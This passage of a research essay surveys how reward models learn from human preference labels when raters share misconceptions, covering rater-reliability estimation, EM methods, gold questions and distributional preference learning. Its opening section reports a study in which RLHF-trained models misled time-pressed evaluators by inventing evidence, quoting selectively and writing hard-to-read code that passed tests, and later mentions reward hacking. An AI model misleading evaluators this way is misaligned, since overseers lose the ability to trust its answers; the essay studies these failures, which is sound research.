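In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human judgements. In their main task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then arguing for its choice. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with two rewards, one learned from people's evaluations of arguments on this task and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They also trained a programming model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, but its reward depended only on whether a program passed two easy tests.

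Thirty-five people judged the reading answers and 10 computing and engineering students judged the programs, on 250 questions per task, before and after the models were trained. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program. Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but it did change how often people thought they were correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
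|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rises of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, people approved wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

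On the reading task, evaluators withheld approval from more than half of the wrong answers before the models were trained, but from only 35% or 30% afterwards. By the jury theorem, a large panel would have rejected the typical wrong answer before training and accepted it afterwards. The models' own arguments misled people, so this shift did not require evaluators to share a belief about the passage. The trained models invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively, and their arguments were more consistent than before. The programs they wrote were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests.

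Two checks suggest that the reward was responsible. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. Error rates also rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible ones.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when raters differ in expertise. These evaluators were competent readers and programmers who lacked time, and most people can't read a passage of that length in three minutes. Wen and colleagues leave testing more and less capable evaluators to future work. The figures also don't show directly that either fitted reward scored a false answer above a true one. The programming reward wasn't fitted to preferences at all. Both models are small by current standards.

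Wen and colleagues cite Sharma and others (2023), who found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model fooled people, they told it to be deceptive. Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction, so their result is better evidence that ordinary training can lead a model to fool people.

### Testing the reward itself

A reward model trained on reversed preference labels can learn the reversed preferences. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) divided a preference dataset into ten equal parts by a measure of preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the parts with negative strength, where the recorded choice contradicted the measured preference, did worse than random guessing on new comparisons. These labels were "incorrect" only in that they contradicted the general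 pattern of preference, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model learns from factually false choices.

A reward model can also be more accurate than its raters. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that existing reward models and automatic metrics outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best annotations can still improve them. This is probably because fitting many labels averages out random error, and because the reward network starts as a language model that has already learned many facts. Averaging doesn't correct a shared misconception. The language model's prior training might, if learning "prefer the true answer" from the majority of prompts is easier than memorising the exceptions. But an average advantage over raters doesn't show that this happens on the questions where most of them are wrong.

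Tests with factual answer keys could settle this if the keys are right. In the factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model must pick the accurate answer from four. The researchers generated some answers normally and others with an instruction to include subtle errors. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked which of the four was most accurate. The researchers dropped the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. Reward models found the test hardest when all the wrong answers were natural mistakes, which suggests that they are good at noticing planted errors. But a misconception shared by both labelling models would be marked correct, and dropping disputed items may remove some of the most informative ones.

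Some of the labels are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from this part of the benchmark and judged about half to be mislabeled. In one, the prompt asked for a description of a frozen Venusian planet, and the answer marked as correct mostly explained that Venus is hot. The items came from a search for likely errors, so the result doesn't show that half of the benchmark is mislabeled. Even if every label were correct, a low score wouldn't show whether the reward model had learned a mistake from its raters or had never learned the fact.

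Replacing raters with automatic fact-checking removes their misconceptions but creates other problems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several training methods of this kind. One of them, FactGRPO, bases its reward mainly on the number of claims in an answer and how many of them are supported. True claims that are irrelevant to the question count as much as relevant ones, so the reward rose as models added them. For every method that produces long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims. The reward used by another method, FLAME, ranked the original model's answers above the trained model's.

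### Varying the share of experts

There appears to be no published experiment that varies the share of experts among the raters, which would be the most direct test of when the fitted reward starts to favour true answers. The closest experiment is in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, which simulated 40,000 labels at a time with error rates from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry rewards did better than rewards trained as ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. But every simulated rater was equally reliable and more likely than not to choose the better answer of any pair, so the experiment varied random error and included no misconceptions.

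MultiPref contains much of what a real test of pooling experts with other raters would need. *ResponseRank* trains on one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair, chosen at random, so about half of its training labels come from experts. But it measures success by agreement with the majority of all four raters, which can't show whether the reward favours the truth.

A suitable experiment would have experts and lay raters label the same pairs, then train separate reward models on the same number of labels, with the expert share ranging from 0% to 100%. It would test each model on gold questions (comparisons whose correct label is known independently of the raters), including common misconceptions. For the experts and lay raters in the earlier example, the mixture formula predicts that the learned reward starts to favour the correct answer at about 31% experts. A real network also uses facts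 from its earlier training and generalises from other prompts, so the change could come at a considerably lower or higher share.

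## Can experts be identified from the comparisons alone?

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training drops the raters' names. A developer who keeps them can see which raters often agree. Several methods use these patterns to estimate how reliable each rater is and give the better ones more weight. These methods work well when raters' mistakes are mostly independent, but they can score the experts as unreliable when most raters share misconceptions on many questions.

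### The best weights when accuracies are known

Suppose the developer already knows how accurate each rater is. Rater i is right with probability qᵢ on a question with two possible answers, raters err independently, and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. By Bayes' rule, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ). Taking logarithms gives each rater a weight of

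wᵢ = log(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)),

and the answer with the larger total weight is the one more likely to be correct. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in the early 1980s, as did Shapley and Grofman.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. When the best rater is right, an equal vote is right if at least two of the other four are also right, which has a probability of 82.1%. When the best rater is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which has a probability of 47.5%. An equal vote is therefore right 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 78.6% of the time. The optimal weights are 2.20 for the best rater and 0.41 for each of the others. The four weaker raters' weights total only 1.62, so the weighted vote always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time. It would take six weaker raters, all in agreement, to outvote the best one.

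A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote counts for the answer they rejected. The developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy, usually from the same labels the weights are meant to correct.

### Estimating reliabilities and rewards together

The usual approach adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater i chooses a over b) = σ(βᵢ(r(a) − r(b))).

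A reliability βᵢ of 1 gives the ordinary model, zero means guessing, and a negative value means the rater tends to choose the answer with the lower reward. For a given pair, the log odds that rater i chooses the higher-reward answer are βᵢ times the reward gap. The reliabilities are therefore proportional to the optimal weights above.

An older alternative, Crowd-BT, assumes that a rater reports the ordinary Bradley-Terry choice with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise. The two models differ on easy pairs. A rater with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 4. A Crowd-BT rater with q = 0.7 picks it 59% and 69% of the time, because the rater reports the opposite choice 30% of the time however large the gap is.

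Knowing either the rewards or the βᵢ would make the other easy to estimate. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and improves the two in turn. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) gives a version for this choice model. The logistic curve makes the equations hard to solve directly, so this version adds a hidden variable to each comparison to make the log-likelihood quadratic.

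In the expectation step, the algorithm takes its current estimates and computes, for each recorded choice, the log odds η = βᵢ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) that the model gave to that choice. The expected value of the hidden variable is then

κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η),

or ¼ when η is zero. This is largest when the model considered the choice a toss-up. With κ fixed, each choice contributes ½βᵢd − ½κβᵢ²d² to the quantity being maximised, where d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

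The maximisation step first holds the rewards fixed and updates each rater's reliability to

βᵢ = Σd/(2Σκd²),

summing over that rater's choices. Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs whose current rewards all differ by 1, and picked the higher-reward answer eight times. The sum of d is 8 − 2 = 6. Starting from β = 1, κ is 0.231 for every choice and the new reliability is 6/4.62, or about 1.30. Further rounds give 1.36 and eventually 1.39, which is log(8/2), the optimal weight for someone who is right 80% of the time. A rater who picked the higher-reward answer only twice would end at −1.39.

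Next the algorithm holds the reliabilities fixed and updates the rewards by solving a weighted least-squares problem. Each choice pulls the gap d towards 1/(2κβᵢ) with weight κβᵢ², so a rater with βᵢ = 0 has no influence. If βᵢ is negative, the target is negative too, and each choice pulls the chosen answer's reward below the rejected answer's.

The algorithm alternates between these two updates until they converge, rescales the rewards to a standard size, and returns to the expectation step. Shejole and colleagues show that the likelihood never falls between rounds and that the estimates converge to a stationary point. That point may not be the best solution overall, and even the best-fitting solution may rank false answers above true ones.

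### What one reliability per rater can represent

If reliabilities can't be negative, the model assumes that every rater chooses the higher-reward answer at least half the time. This works for random error, since a rater who often slips gets a low β. But if the true answer has the higher reward, the model can't describe lay raters who pick it 30% of the time. The closest it can come is β = 0, which treats their labels as coin tosses.

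Suppose a fit to the Pennsylvania pair has one nonnegative reliability for experts, who are right 95% of the time, and another for lay raters, who are right 30% of the time. If the fit ranks Harrisburg first, it does best by setting the lay raters' reliability to zero, which treats their labels as random guesses and raises the average loss on them from 0.61 to 0.69. If it ranks Philadelphia first, it does best by setting the experts' reliability to zero, which raises the average loss on their labels from 0.20 to 0.69. The fit with the lower overall loss ranks Harrisburg first once experts make up more than about 14% of the pool, compared with 31% when all labels count equally.

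The threshold falls because the lay raters' labels are split almost evenly, so ignoring them loses little information. If 90% of lay raters chose Philadelphia, the threshold would be 43%, only slightly below the 47% for ordinary pooling. The calculation also assumes the developer already knows which group each label came from.

Negative reliabilities let the model represent raters who are systematically wrong, but giving a rater one negative reliability for all questions treats them as wrong about everything. People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania may be right about most other states.

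Negative reliabilities also create an ambiguity. The predictions depend only on the product βᵢ(r(a) − r(b)), so reversing the sign of every β and every r leaves the fit unchanged. In one solution, Philadelphia's reward is 2 higher than Harrisburg's, seven raters have a reliability of 1, and three have −1. In the other, Harrisburg's reward is 2 higher, the seven have −1, and the three have 1. Both solutions give each of the seven an 88% chance of choosing Philadelphia and each of the three a 12% chance, so more comparisons cannot distinguish them.

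Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that if the comparisons link all the answers and the raters' comparisons overlap enough, any two solutions with the same predictions have rewards related by r′ = a·r + b and reliabilities related by β′ = β/a, where a is any nonzero number. Fixing the scale of the reliabilities leaves only the sign of a and the constant b undetermined, and b has no effect on choices. Choosing the sign requires an assumption, such as that most raters are reliable, or outside information, such as gold questions.

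### A constructed case in which the experts look unreliable

This constructed example shows what happens when the assumption about the majority is wrong. Ten raters answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. Three of the raters are experts who are always right. The other seven are lay raters who share a misconception that leads them all to answer six of the questions wrong. All ten raters are right on the other four.

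A simpler form of EM, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, is enough here. It has a hidden correct label for each question, instead of a reward for each answer, and an accuracy for each rater. It alternates between using the optimal weights to compute the probability that each label is correct and using those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's accuracy. It commonly starts from the majority's answer to each question. The example adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record to keep the accuracy estimates from being exactly 0 or 1.

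| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Estimated accuracy | Weight | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 10 of 10 | 11/12 = 0.92 | +2.40 | 4 of 10 |
| Each expert | 4 of 10 | 5/12 = 0.42 | −0.34 | 10 of 10 |

The experts' weights are negative, so the algorithm counts their dissent on the six contested questions as further evidence for the misconception. The log odds in its favour are 7 × 2.40 + 3 × 0.34, or about 17.8, so the estimated chance that the lay raters are wrong is about 1 in 50 million. The next round produces practically the same accuracies, and the algorithm stops. An equal vote would have given the same six wrong answers, but it would not have treated the experts as less accurate than guessers.

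If the algorithm had started from the correct labels, the two estimated accuracies would have been exactly swapped, and the log odds would have favored the correct answer to each contested question by about 9.5. This solution is also stable, but a more thorough search wouldn't settle on it because it fits the labels less well. Without smoothing, the best log-likelihood is −20.2 if the lay raters are right and −47.1 if the experts are, because treating the experts as right makes all 70 lay labels look noisy instead of only the experts' 30.

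The result depends on how the lay raters answer other questions. Suppose three lay raters are wrong on each of seven questions, a different three each time, so that every lay rater is wrong on three of the seven. On an eighth question, all seven lay raters share a misconception. The experts are again always right. The majority is correct on the first seven questions, so experts agree with it on seven of eight and lay raters on five of eight. Their smoothed accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6, which give weights of 1.39 and 0.41. On the eighth question, the three experts' total weight of 4.16 now exceeds the seven lay raters' 2.84, so the weighted vote gives the correct answer even though most raters rejected it.

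Joint estimation can therefore recover the answers of a minority of experts when lay raters make enough independent mistakes on other questions to show who is more accurate. With a second misconception question added to this example, the initial estimates follow the lay raters on both, but the next round corrects them. With three such questions, every rater agrees with the majority on exactly seven of ten, so all the weights stay equal and the estimates remain wrong on all three.

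### How researchers have tested these methods

Early work on choosing raters assumed that their reliability was already known. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulated four raters, each specialising in a different part of a simple control task. A learning algorithm asked either a random rater or the one most reliable for that comparison. Choosing the most reliable rater raised the average final score over five runs from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart, and from 259 to 890 for controlling a walking figure. Scores varied widely between runs on the pole task.

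The algorithm was given the teachers' true reliabilities, so the experiment measured how much knowing them would help. Daniels-Koch and Freedman leave estimating reliability from the answers to future work, and say their preliminary attempts suggest it is difficult. None of their simulated teachers had a negative reliability, so no group of them could share a misconception.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the most reliable teacher isn't always the most useful one to ask. Occasional mistakes on close pairs help show how much better one restaurant is than another, and a teacher who always picks the better one makes no such mistakes. For each question, the paper's algorithm picked whichever of 21 simulated teachers, with known reliabilities between 0 and 4, would most reduce the expected error in the learned reward. Over 100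 questions, this worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher. The algorithm tended to ask reliable teachers first, to learn which features of a restaurant were good, and less reliable ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs converge to the true reward if every rater's reliability is positive and finite. That condition rules out shared misconceptions, and they acknowledge that their model of human choice leaves out systematic biases.

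Later methods estimate reliability from the labels. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) has every rater label every pair of answers and measures how the labels vary together. Each label is +1 or −1, depending on which answer the rater chose. If two raters pick the better answer with probabilities q₁ and q₂, their errors are independent, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one, the average product of their labels is (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1). Accurate raters therefore agree with each other often, and the table of these products shows each rater's accuracy relative to chance, up to a common sign. The method uses the table's main pattern, its leading eigenvector, as the raters' weights.

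Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds of 7 raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. Most raters were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The gain was larger when raters differed more in accuracy. In most crowds, the weighted labels were also more accurate than the best individual rater.

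The researchers assume that raters err independently and that at least 51% of them judge by the true reward. They simulated a group that shared a different view, but only as a minority. Of 15 raters, 11 judged a hopping robot by its forward speed and four by the height of its jumps. The weights separated the two groups at about zero. With 150 raters split 110 to 40, an automatic clustering step found two groups, and the labels it then derived for each had error rates of about 0% and 1%. When the robot had learned to satisfy both groups, their choices no longer differed and the method found only one group.

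This helps detect a dissenting group in a crowd, but the weights don't show whether its members are experts, cranks or people with different tastes. In the constructed example with six misconceptions, the method would give each lay rater a weight of 1 and each expert a weight of −1/3, if the order of the answers is balanced so that the labels average zero.

Shejole and colleagues used human labels for questions with known factual answers. In their larger dataset, 4,091 online workers made about 250,000 judgements about which of two people was older, based on their faces. Their EM algorithm ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley-Terry. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, their algorithm scored 69.6% and plain Bradley-Terry 68.0%, while Crowd-BT did best with 70.0%.

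The gain on faces is tiny, perhaps because the dataset already excluded workers who failed easy test questions. Some of the remaining errors probably involve people who look older or younger than they are. Workers would share these errors, so giving some workers more weight wouldn't remove them.

Reliability estimates helped more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers to the face data. These workers guessed, always chose the same side, or reversed the true order. Methods that estimate reliability kept most of their accuracy, while plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated. But the added workers were never a majority, making up at most 44.4% of the total.

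In a separate simulation, Shejole and colleagues drew workers' reliabilities evenly between −1 and 1, so about half of the workers tended to reverse the order, and their method still did well. In such a population, the comparisons provide no evidence for either sign of the rewards, so the method's success must also depend on choosing the sign some other way. Rescaling the rewards to a standard size doesn't determine the sign, because multiplying them all by −1 leaves their size unchanged.

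Of these researchers, only Hosseini and colleagues report what happens when most raters are wrong. Their method starts by treating all raters as equally reliable and setting every reward to zero, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which moves towards what most raters prefer. The method then gives more weight to raters who agree with the emerging reward and less to those who guess, and it reverses the labels of those who consistently disagree.

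The test used simulated comparisons by four raters and repeated each set-up 200 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Raters | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

A large random start gives the reward an arbitrary direction before the first label, and the reliability updates can lock that direction in. This start did better with three reversed raters only because it followed the majority less consistently. Hosseini and colleagues also tried every mixture of reliable, guessing and reversed raters in groups of ten. Starting from zero, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, near chance when the two were equal in number, and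 wrong when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones. Guessers made little difference except when those two counts were close.

When most raters are reliable, reversing the answers of the rest can recover a lot of information. On a simulated robot-arm task with three reliable raters and one reversed, the method reached a success rate of about 85%, while two methods that don't track individual raters stayed near zero. A consistently reversed rater was also more useful than a guesser. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, two reliable raters, two guessers and one reversed rater produced an average score of 533, compared with 263 when a third guesser replaced the reversed rater.

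The wrong majority in these tests is wrong about every comparison, whereas lay raters with a few misconceptions are wrong only about some and judge the rest reasonably well. The test closest to that case had a single rater who reversed a random quarter or half of their choices. The method gave that rater a reliability near zero or slightly above it, and the reward still came out right. But those reversals were random and the other three raters were reliable, so the test doesn't cover many people making the same mistake on the same questions.

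### A test with language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied reliability estimates to the training of chatbots. They use Dawid and Skene's EM with three possible labels, one for each answer and one for a tie. Each rater has a table C of probabilities, in which C(t, k) is the chance of giving label k when the true label is t. The expectation step computes the probability of each true label as

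P(t | labels) ∝ π(t) · Πⱼ C⁽ʲ⁾(t, kⱼ),

where π(t) is how common label t is overall and kⱼ is the label that rater j gave. The maximisation step sets each C(t, k) to the proportion of the time that the rater gave label k on comparisons whose true label is estimated to be t. A rater's reliability is the average chance of giving the correct label.

Huang and colleagues then train with direct preference optimization and two similar methods. They drop pairs whose most probable label is a tie, and give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree on them. They use two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts labelled the same pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so they treat each of six positions in its list of labels as if it were one person.

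Using the reliability estimates improved 32 of 36 results and lowered four, across two language models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures. For example, on a benchmark of difficult requests, Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization won 46.6% of comparisons with an older GPT-4 model, up from 43.7% without the estimates. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimates lowered the figure from 78.2% to 77.1%.

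Part of the benefit may come from discarding disputed pairs. The share of MultiPref comparisons labelled as ties rose from 12% under equal voting to 29%. However, dropping the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence raised the Llama result only to 45.2%, so the reliability estimates also seem to help.

The benchmarks measure how often a model's answers win against another model's, so they don't show whether training made the answers more accurate. Huang and colleagues also didn't test what happens when most raters share an error. Their breakdown of MultiPref reliabilities, which average 0.65, doesn't compare experts with ordinary crowdworkers. That comparison would show whether agreement between raters is a usable sign of expertise in real preference data.

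Their weighting by agreement only partly protects against a shared misconception. If we use the estimated accuracies from the constructed example as reliabilities, the six false answers get a training weight of 0.67, compared with 0.88 for questions on which everyone agrees. The model would still learn the misconception, but somewhat more slowly. If no expert had labelled those questions, the false answers would also get 0.88.

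### Expertise that varies by topic

All the methods above that estimate reliability give each rater a single value, even one whose expertise is limited to a few topics. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time on medical questions, which make up a tenth of her work, and 60% of the time on everything else. Her overall accuracy is 63.5%, which gives her a weight of 0.55. On medical questions, her weight should be 2.94. With the single estimate, two lay raters who are each right 60% of the time outvote her on medicine, since their combined weight is 0.81.

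The obvious remedy, a separate reliability for each rater and topic, takes far more data. In MultiPref, each of the 227 raters gave about 184 labels on average, or about nine per topic if spread over 20 topics. Even if the correct answers were known, an accuracy of 70% estimated from nine labels would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is too imprecise to separate an expert from an average rater.

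Estimating a separate reliability for each topic also multiplies the sign ambiguity. If topics share neither reliabilities nor rewards, reversing the signs of both within a single topic leaves the fit unchanged. With 20 topics, 2²⁰ (about a million) solutions therefore predict the same choices. Choosing among them requires assuming that most raters are reliable on every topic, not just overall, and this is least plausible for specialised topics.

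A compromise is to predict reliability from information about the rater. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace βᵢ with a function of the rater's context x,

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x),

where ψ₀ and ψ are known features and the algorithm learns the coefficients γ along with the reward. The value can be negative. The fixed term ψ₀ removes the sign ambiguity, because reversing γ and the reward no longer reverses the whole function. But the researcher chooses ψ₀, so the assumption about who is reliable enters there. The proof that the algorithm finds the true reward also requires it to start sufficiently close to that reward.

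For language models, Liu and colleagues suggest using demographic details such as age and gender as the context, which they treat as independent of the prompt. A rater would then be equally reliable on every topic. The same formula could allow for specialisation if x included both the rater's training and the subject of the prompt, but that training would have to be recorded.

Demographic details may not be good substitutes for such a record. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied how 1,394 raters used a 0-to-100 scale to score chatbot answers. Age, region, education, politics and fluency in English had no statistically reliable relation to the differences between raters, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in how high their scores were overall. This is only indirect evidence, because raters can use a scale differently without being less accurate.

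Tracking individual raters doesn't necessarily change which answer wins. Raj's method adjusts the shared reward to each rater's use of the scale, which reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%. But the adjustment didn't change the order of the answers, so the reward picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs both before and after.

Even topics may be too broad, since someone who knows most state capitals can still be wrong about Pennsylvania's. In the extreme case, each rater has a separate reliability for every question and a single label from which to estimate it. If seven raters then choose Philadelphia and three choose Harrisburg, the labels fit equally well whether the seven know the capital or the three do.

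## What added information lets a minority of experts prevail?

The three raters who know the capital can outweigh the seven who don't only with information from outside the comparisons, such as a few known answers or a source that raters can check. The options below are ordered roughly from the least added information to the most.

### Locating the disputed answers

A developer can look for disagreement before paying for any new information. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so an answer that divides raters can score the same as one that they all find mediocre. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which fits a spread of values for each answer. One version gives answer a a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and predicts

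P(a chosen over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the probability among ten fixed values between 0 and 1. In both, the spread stands for hidden context and not for a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as labels accumulate.

The fitted spreads also give a measure for the whole dataset, the explained variance

r² = Var[μ]/(Var[μ] + E[s²]).

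This is the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves account for. The rest comes from hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some comparisons record the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The prompts in the two parts differed enough that a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when both used the same objective, so the experiment mixes human disagreement with a language model's imitation of it. With the normal version, explained variance was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined.

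Cautious scoring ranks answers by the first percentile of the fitted distribution instead of the mean. A test of this method used 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each with one safe and one unsafe response.

| Reward fitted to the combined labels | Unsafe response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
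| Normal spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious version scored the unsafe response higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary reward. The gain came from the caution, since without it both versions did worse than the ordinary reward.

Cautious scoring suits harmful requests because refusing is usually acceptable, but on factual questions it tends to favour evasion. Suppose raters are judging answers to "What is the capital of Pennsylvania?" 30% value "Harrisburg" at 1 and "Philadelphia" at 0, the other 70% do the reverse, and everyone values "I don't know" at 0.4. The first percentile is 0 for both cities, so cautious scoring ranks "I don't know" first. The result would be the same if the two groups swapped beliefs, because the spread measures disagreement and doesn't identify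 which raters are right. If every rater believed the capital was Philadelphia, there would be no spread and the false answer would rank first.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has the same limit. It lowers the reward where three simulated raters disagree, measured by the standard deviation of their scores. One rater consistently favors a deceptive option, and another scores it erratically. If all three gave it the same high score, the standard deviation would be zero and the option would keep its full reward.

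In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that pairwise choices alone can't identify both the mean and the variance of the rewards. If 70% of raters choose Philadelphia, a mean lead of 0.74 fits the data equally well whether both answers have a standard deviation of 1 or one has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the other has none. Cautious scoring ranks Harrisburg first if Philadelphia has all the spread, but not if Harrisburg has it. Fang and colleagues prove that adding two rough labels on individual answers is enough to identify both the mean and the variance, and they report better rewards on four datasets where raters disagree. With those labels, a developer can use the spread to choose which prompts to send to experts.

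### Gold questions and credentials

A gold question has a label that the developer already knows, so it can settle which group of raters is reliable when reliability estimates leave that open. Knowing that Harrisburg deserves the higher reward rules out the solution that treats the seven raters who chose Philadelphia as reliable. If reliability varies by topic, each topic needs at least one gold question.

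The choice of gold questions matters as much as their number. In the earlier example, three experts are always right and seven lay raters share misconceptions on six of ten questions. Suppose the developer estimates each rater's accuracy from only two gold questions, with the same smoothing as before, and uses the optimal weights on the other eight.

| Gold questions | Weight of a lay rater | Weight of an expert | Result on the other eight questions |
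|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy ones | +1.10 | +1.10 | Wrong on all six misconceptions |
| Two misconceptions | −1.10 | +1.10 | Right on the other four misconceptions, wrong on all four easy questions |
| One of each | 0 | +1.10 | Right on all eight |

Easy gold questions make all the raters look equally accurate, so the majority still wins. Gold questions that test only misconceptions make the lay raters look wrong about everything, and the weighted vote then rejects answers that all ten raters correctly prefer. A developer therefore needs both kinds of question, and would do best to record each rater's accuracy on each separately.

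A random set of questions won't reliably include any that involve a misconception. If one question in ten does, a random set of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none. But once a developer has found suitable questions, a few are enough to separate most experts from most lay raters. If experts answer each question correctly 95% of the time and lay raters 30%, a pass mark of seven out of ten will pass 99.9% of experts and about 1% of lay raters.

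Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions for preference data should have clear answers and look like ordinary comparisons. They recommend a few tens to about a hundred questions, partly because raters can exploit a small set. They find candidates by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on most of six datasets.

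They then recruited 90 raters online and compared these gold questions with attention checks that tell the rater which option to pick. Raters who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and this difference was larger than the one for the attention checks.

This selection method is poorly suited to finding misconceptions. If 70% of raters choose the false answer, a reward model that has learned their choices is fairly uncertain, so the pair is unlikely to be selected. If 98% choose it, the model is confident, and the misconception could enter the answer key, which would cause the experts to fail. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which could remove a wrong key but wouldn't add the contested questions that the search left out.

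They also analyse paying a bonus to raters who pass the gold questions. Raters who expect to pass easily can relax until they are close to the threshold, so adding gold questions improves the scheme much more slowly than ordinary statistics suggests. A bonus can motivate more effort, but a rater who is wrongly sure that Philadelphia is the capital sees no need to try harder.

Checking raters without an answer key is expensive. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many of a rater's labels an expert must inspect to tell whether the rater is careful or careless. The number was between 100 and 500 on three of four datasets, because many pairs were close calls. They remark that a company that can pay experts to inspect that many labels could hire them to label the data instead.

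A cheaper alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and check whether they choose the same answer. This suits questions of taste, since nobody has to decide which answer is right. But a rater with a consistent misconception will choose the same wrong answer both times and pass.

Gold questions are harder to use when the raters are a chatbot's own users, because the company doesn't choose what they ask. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users would pick the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time counts as half attentive. The company needs experts only to estimate the 70%, which takes a few tens of labelled samples. It can then train on the labels of attentive users.

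Attentiveness in this model runs from 0 to 1, so it can't represent a user who systematically picks the worse answer. It also describes the user as a whole, and an attentive user's misconceptions stay in the data. Cai and Li consider users the best experts on answers to their own questions. That is plausible for questions about the user's own needs, but people often ask about facts because they don't know them.

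Credentials are easier to check than answers. They work best when they match the subject closely, as a medical licence does for questions about drug doses. They help little with common misconceptions about subjects outside any profession, as the MIT students' answers about Pennsylvania showed.

A developer can also use a small set of expert labels to judge other labels directly, whoever gave them. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each training label moves a reward model towards or away from expert feedback. A developer could then inspect or drop the labels that move the model furthest away, provided the expert set covers similar mistakes.

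### Linking labels to raters and types

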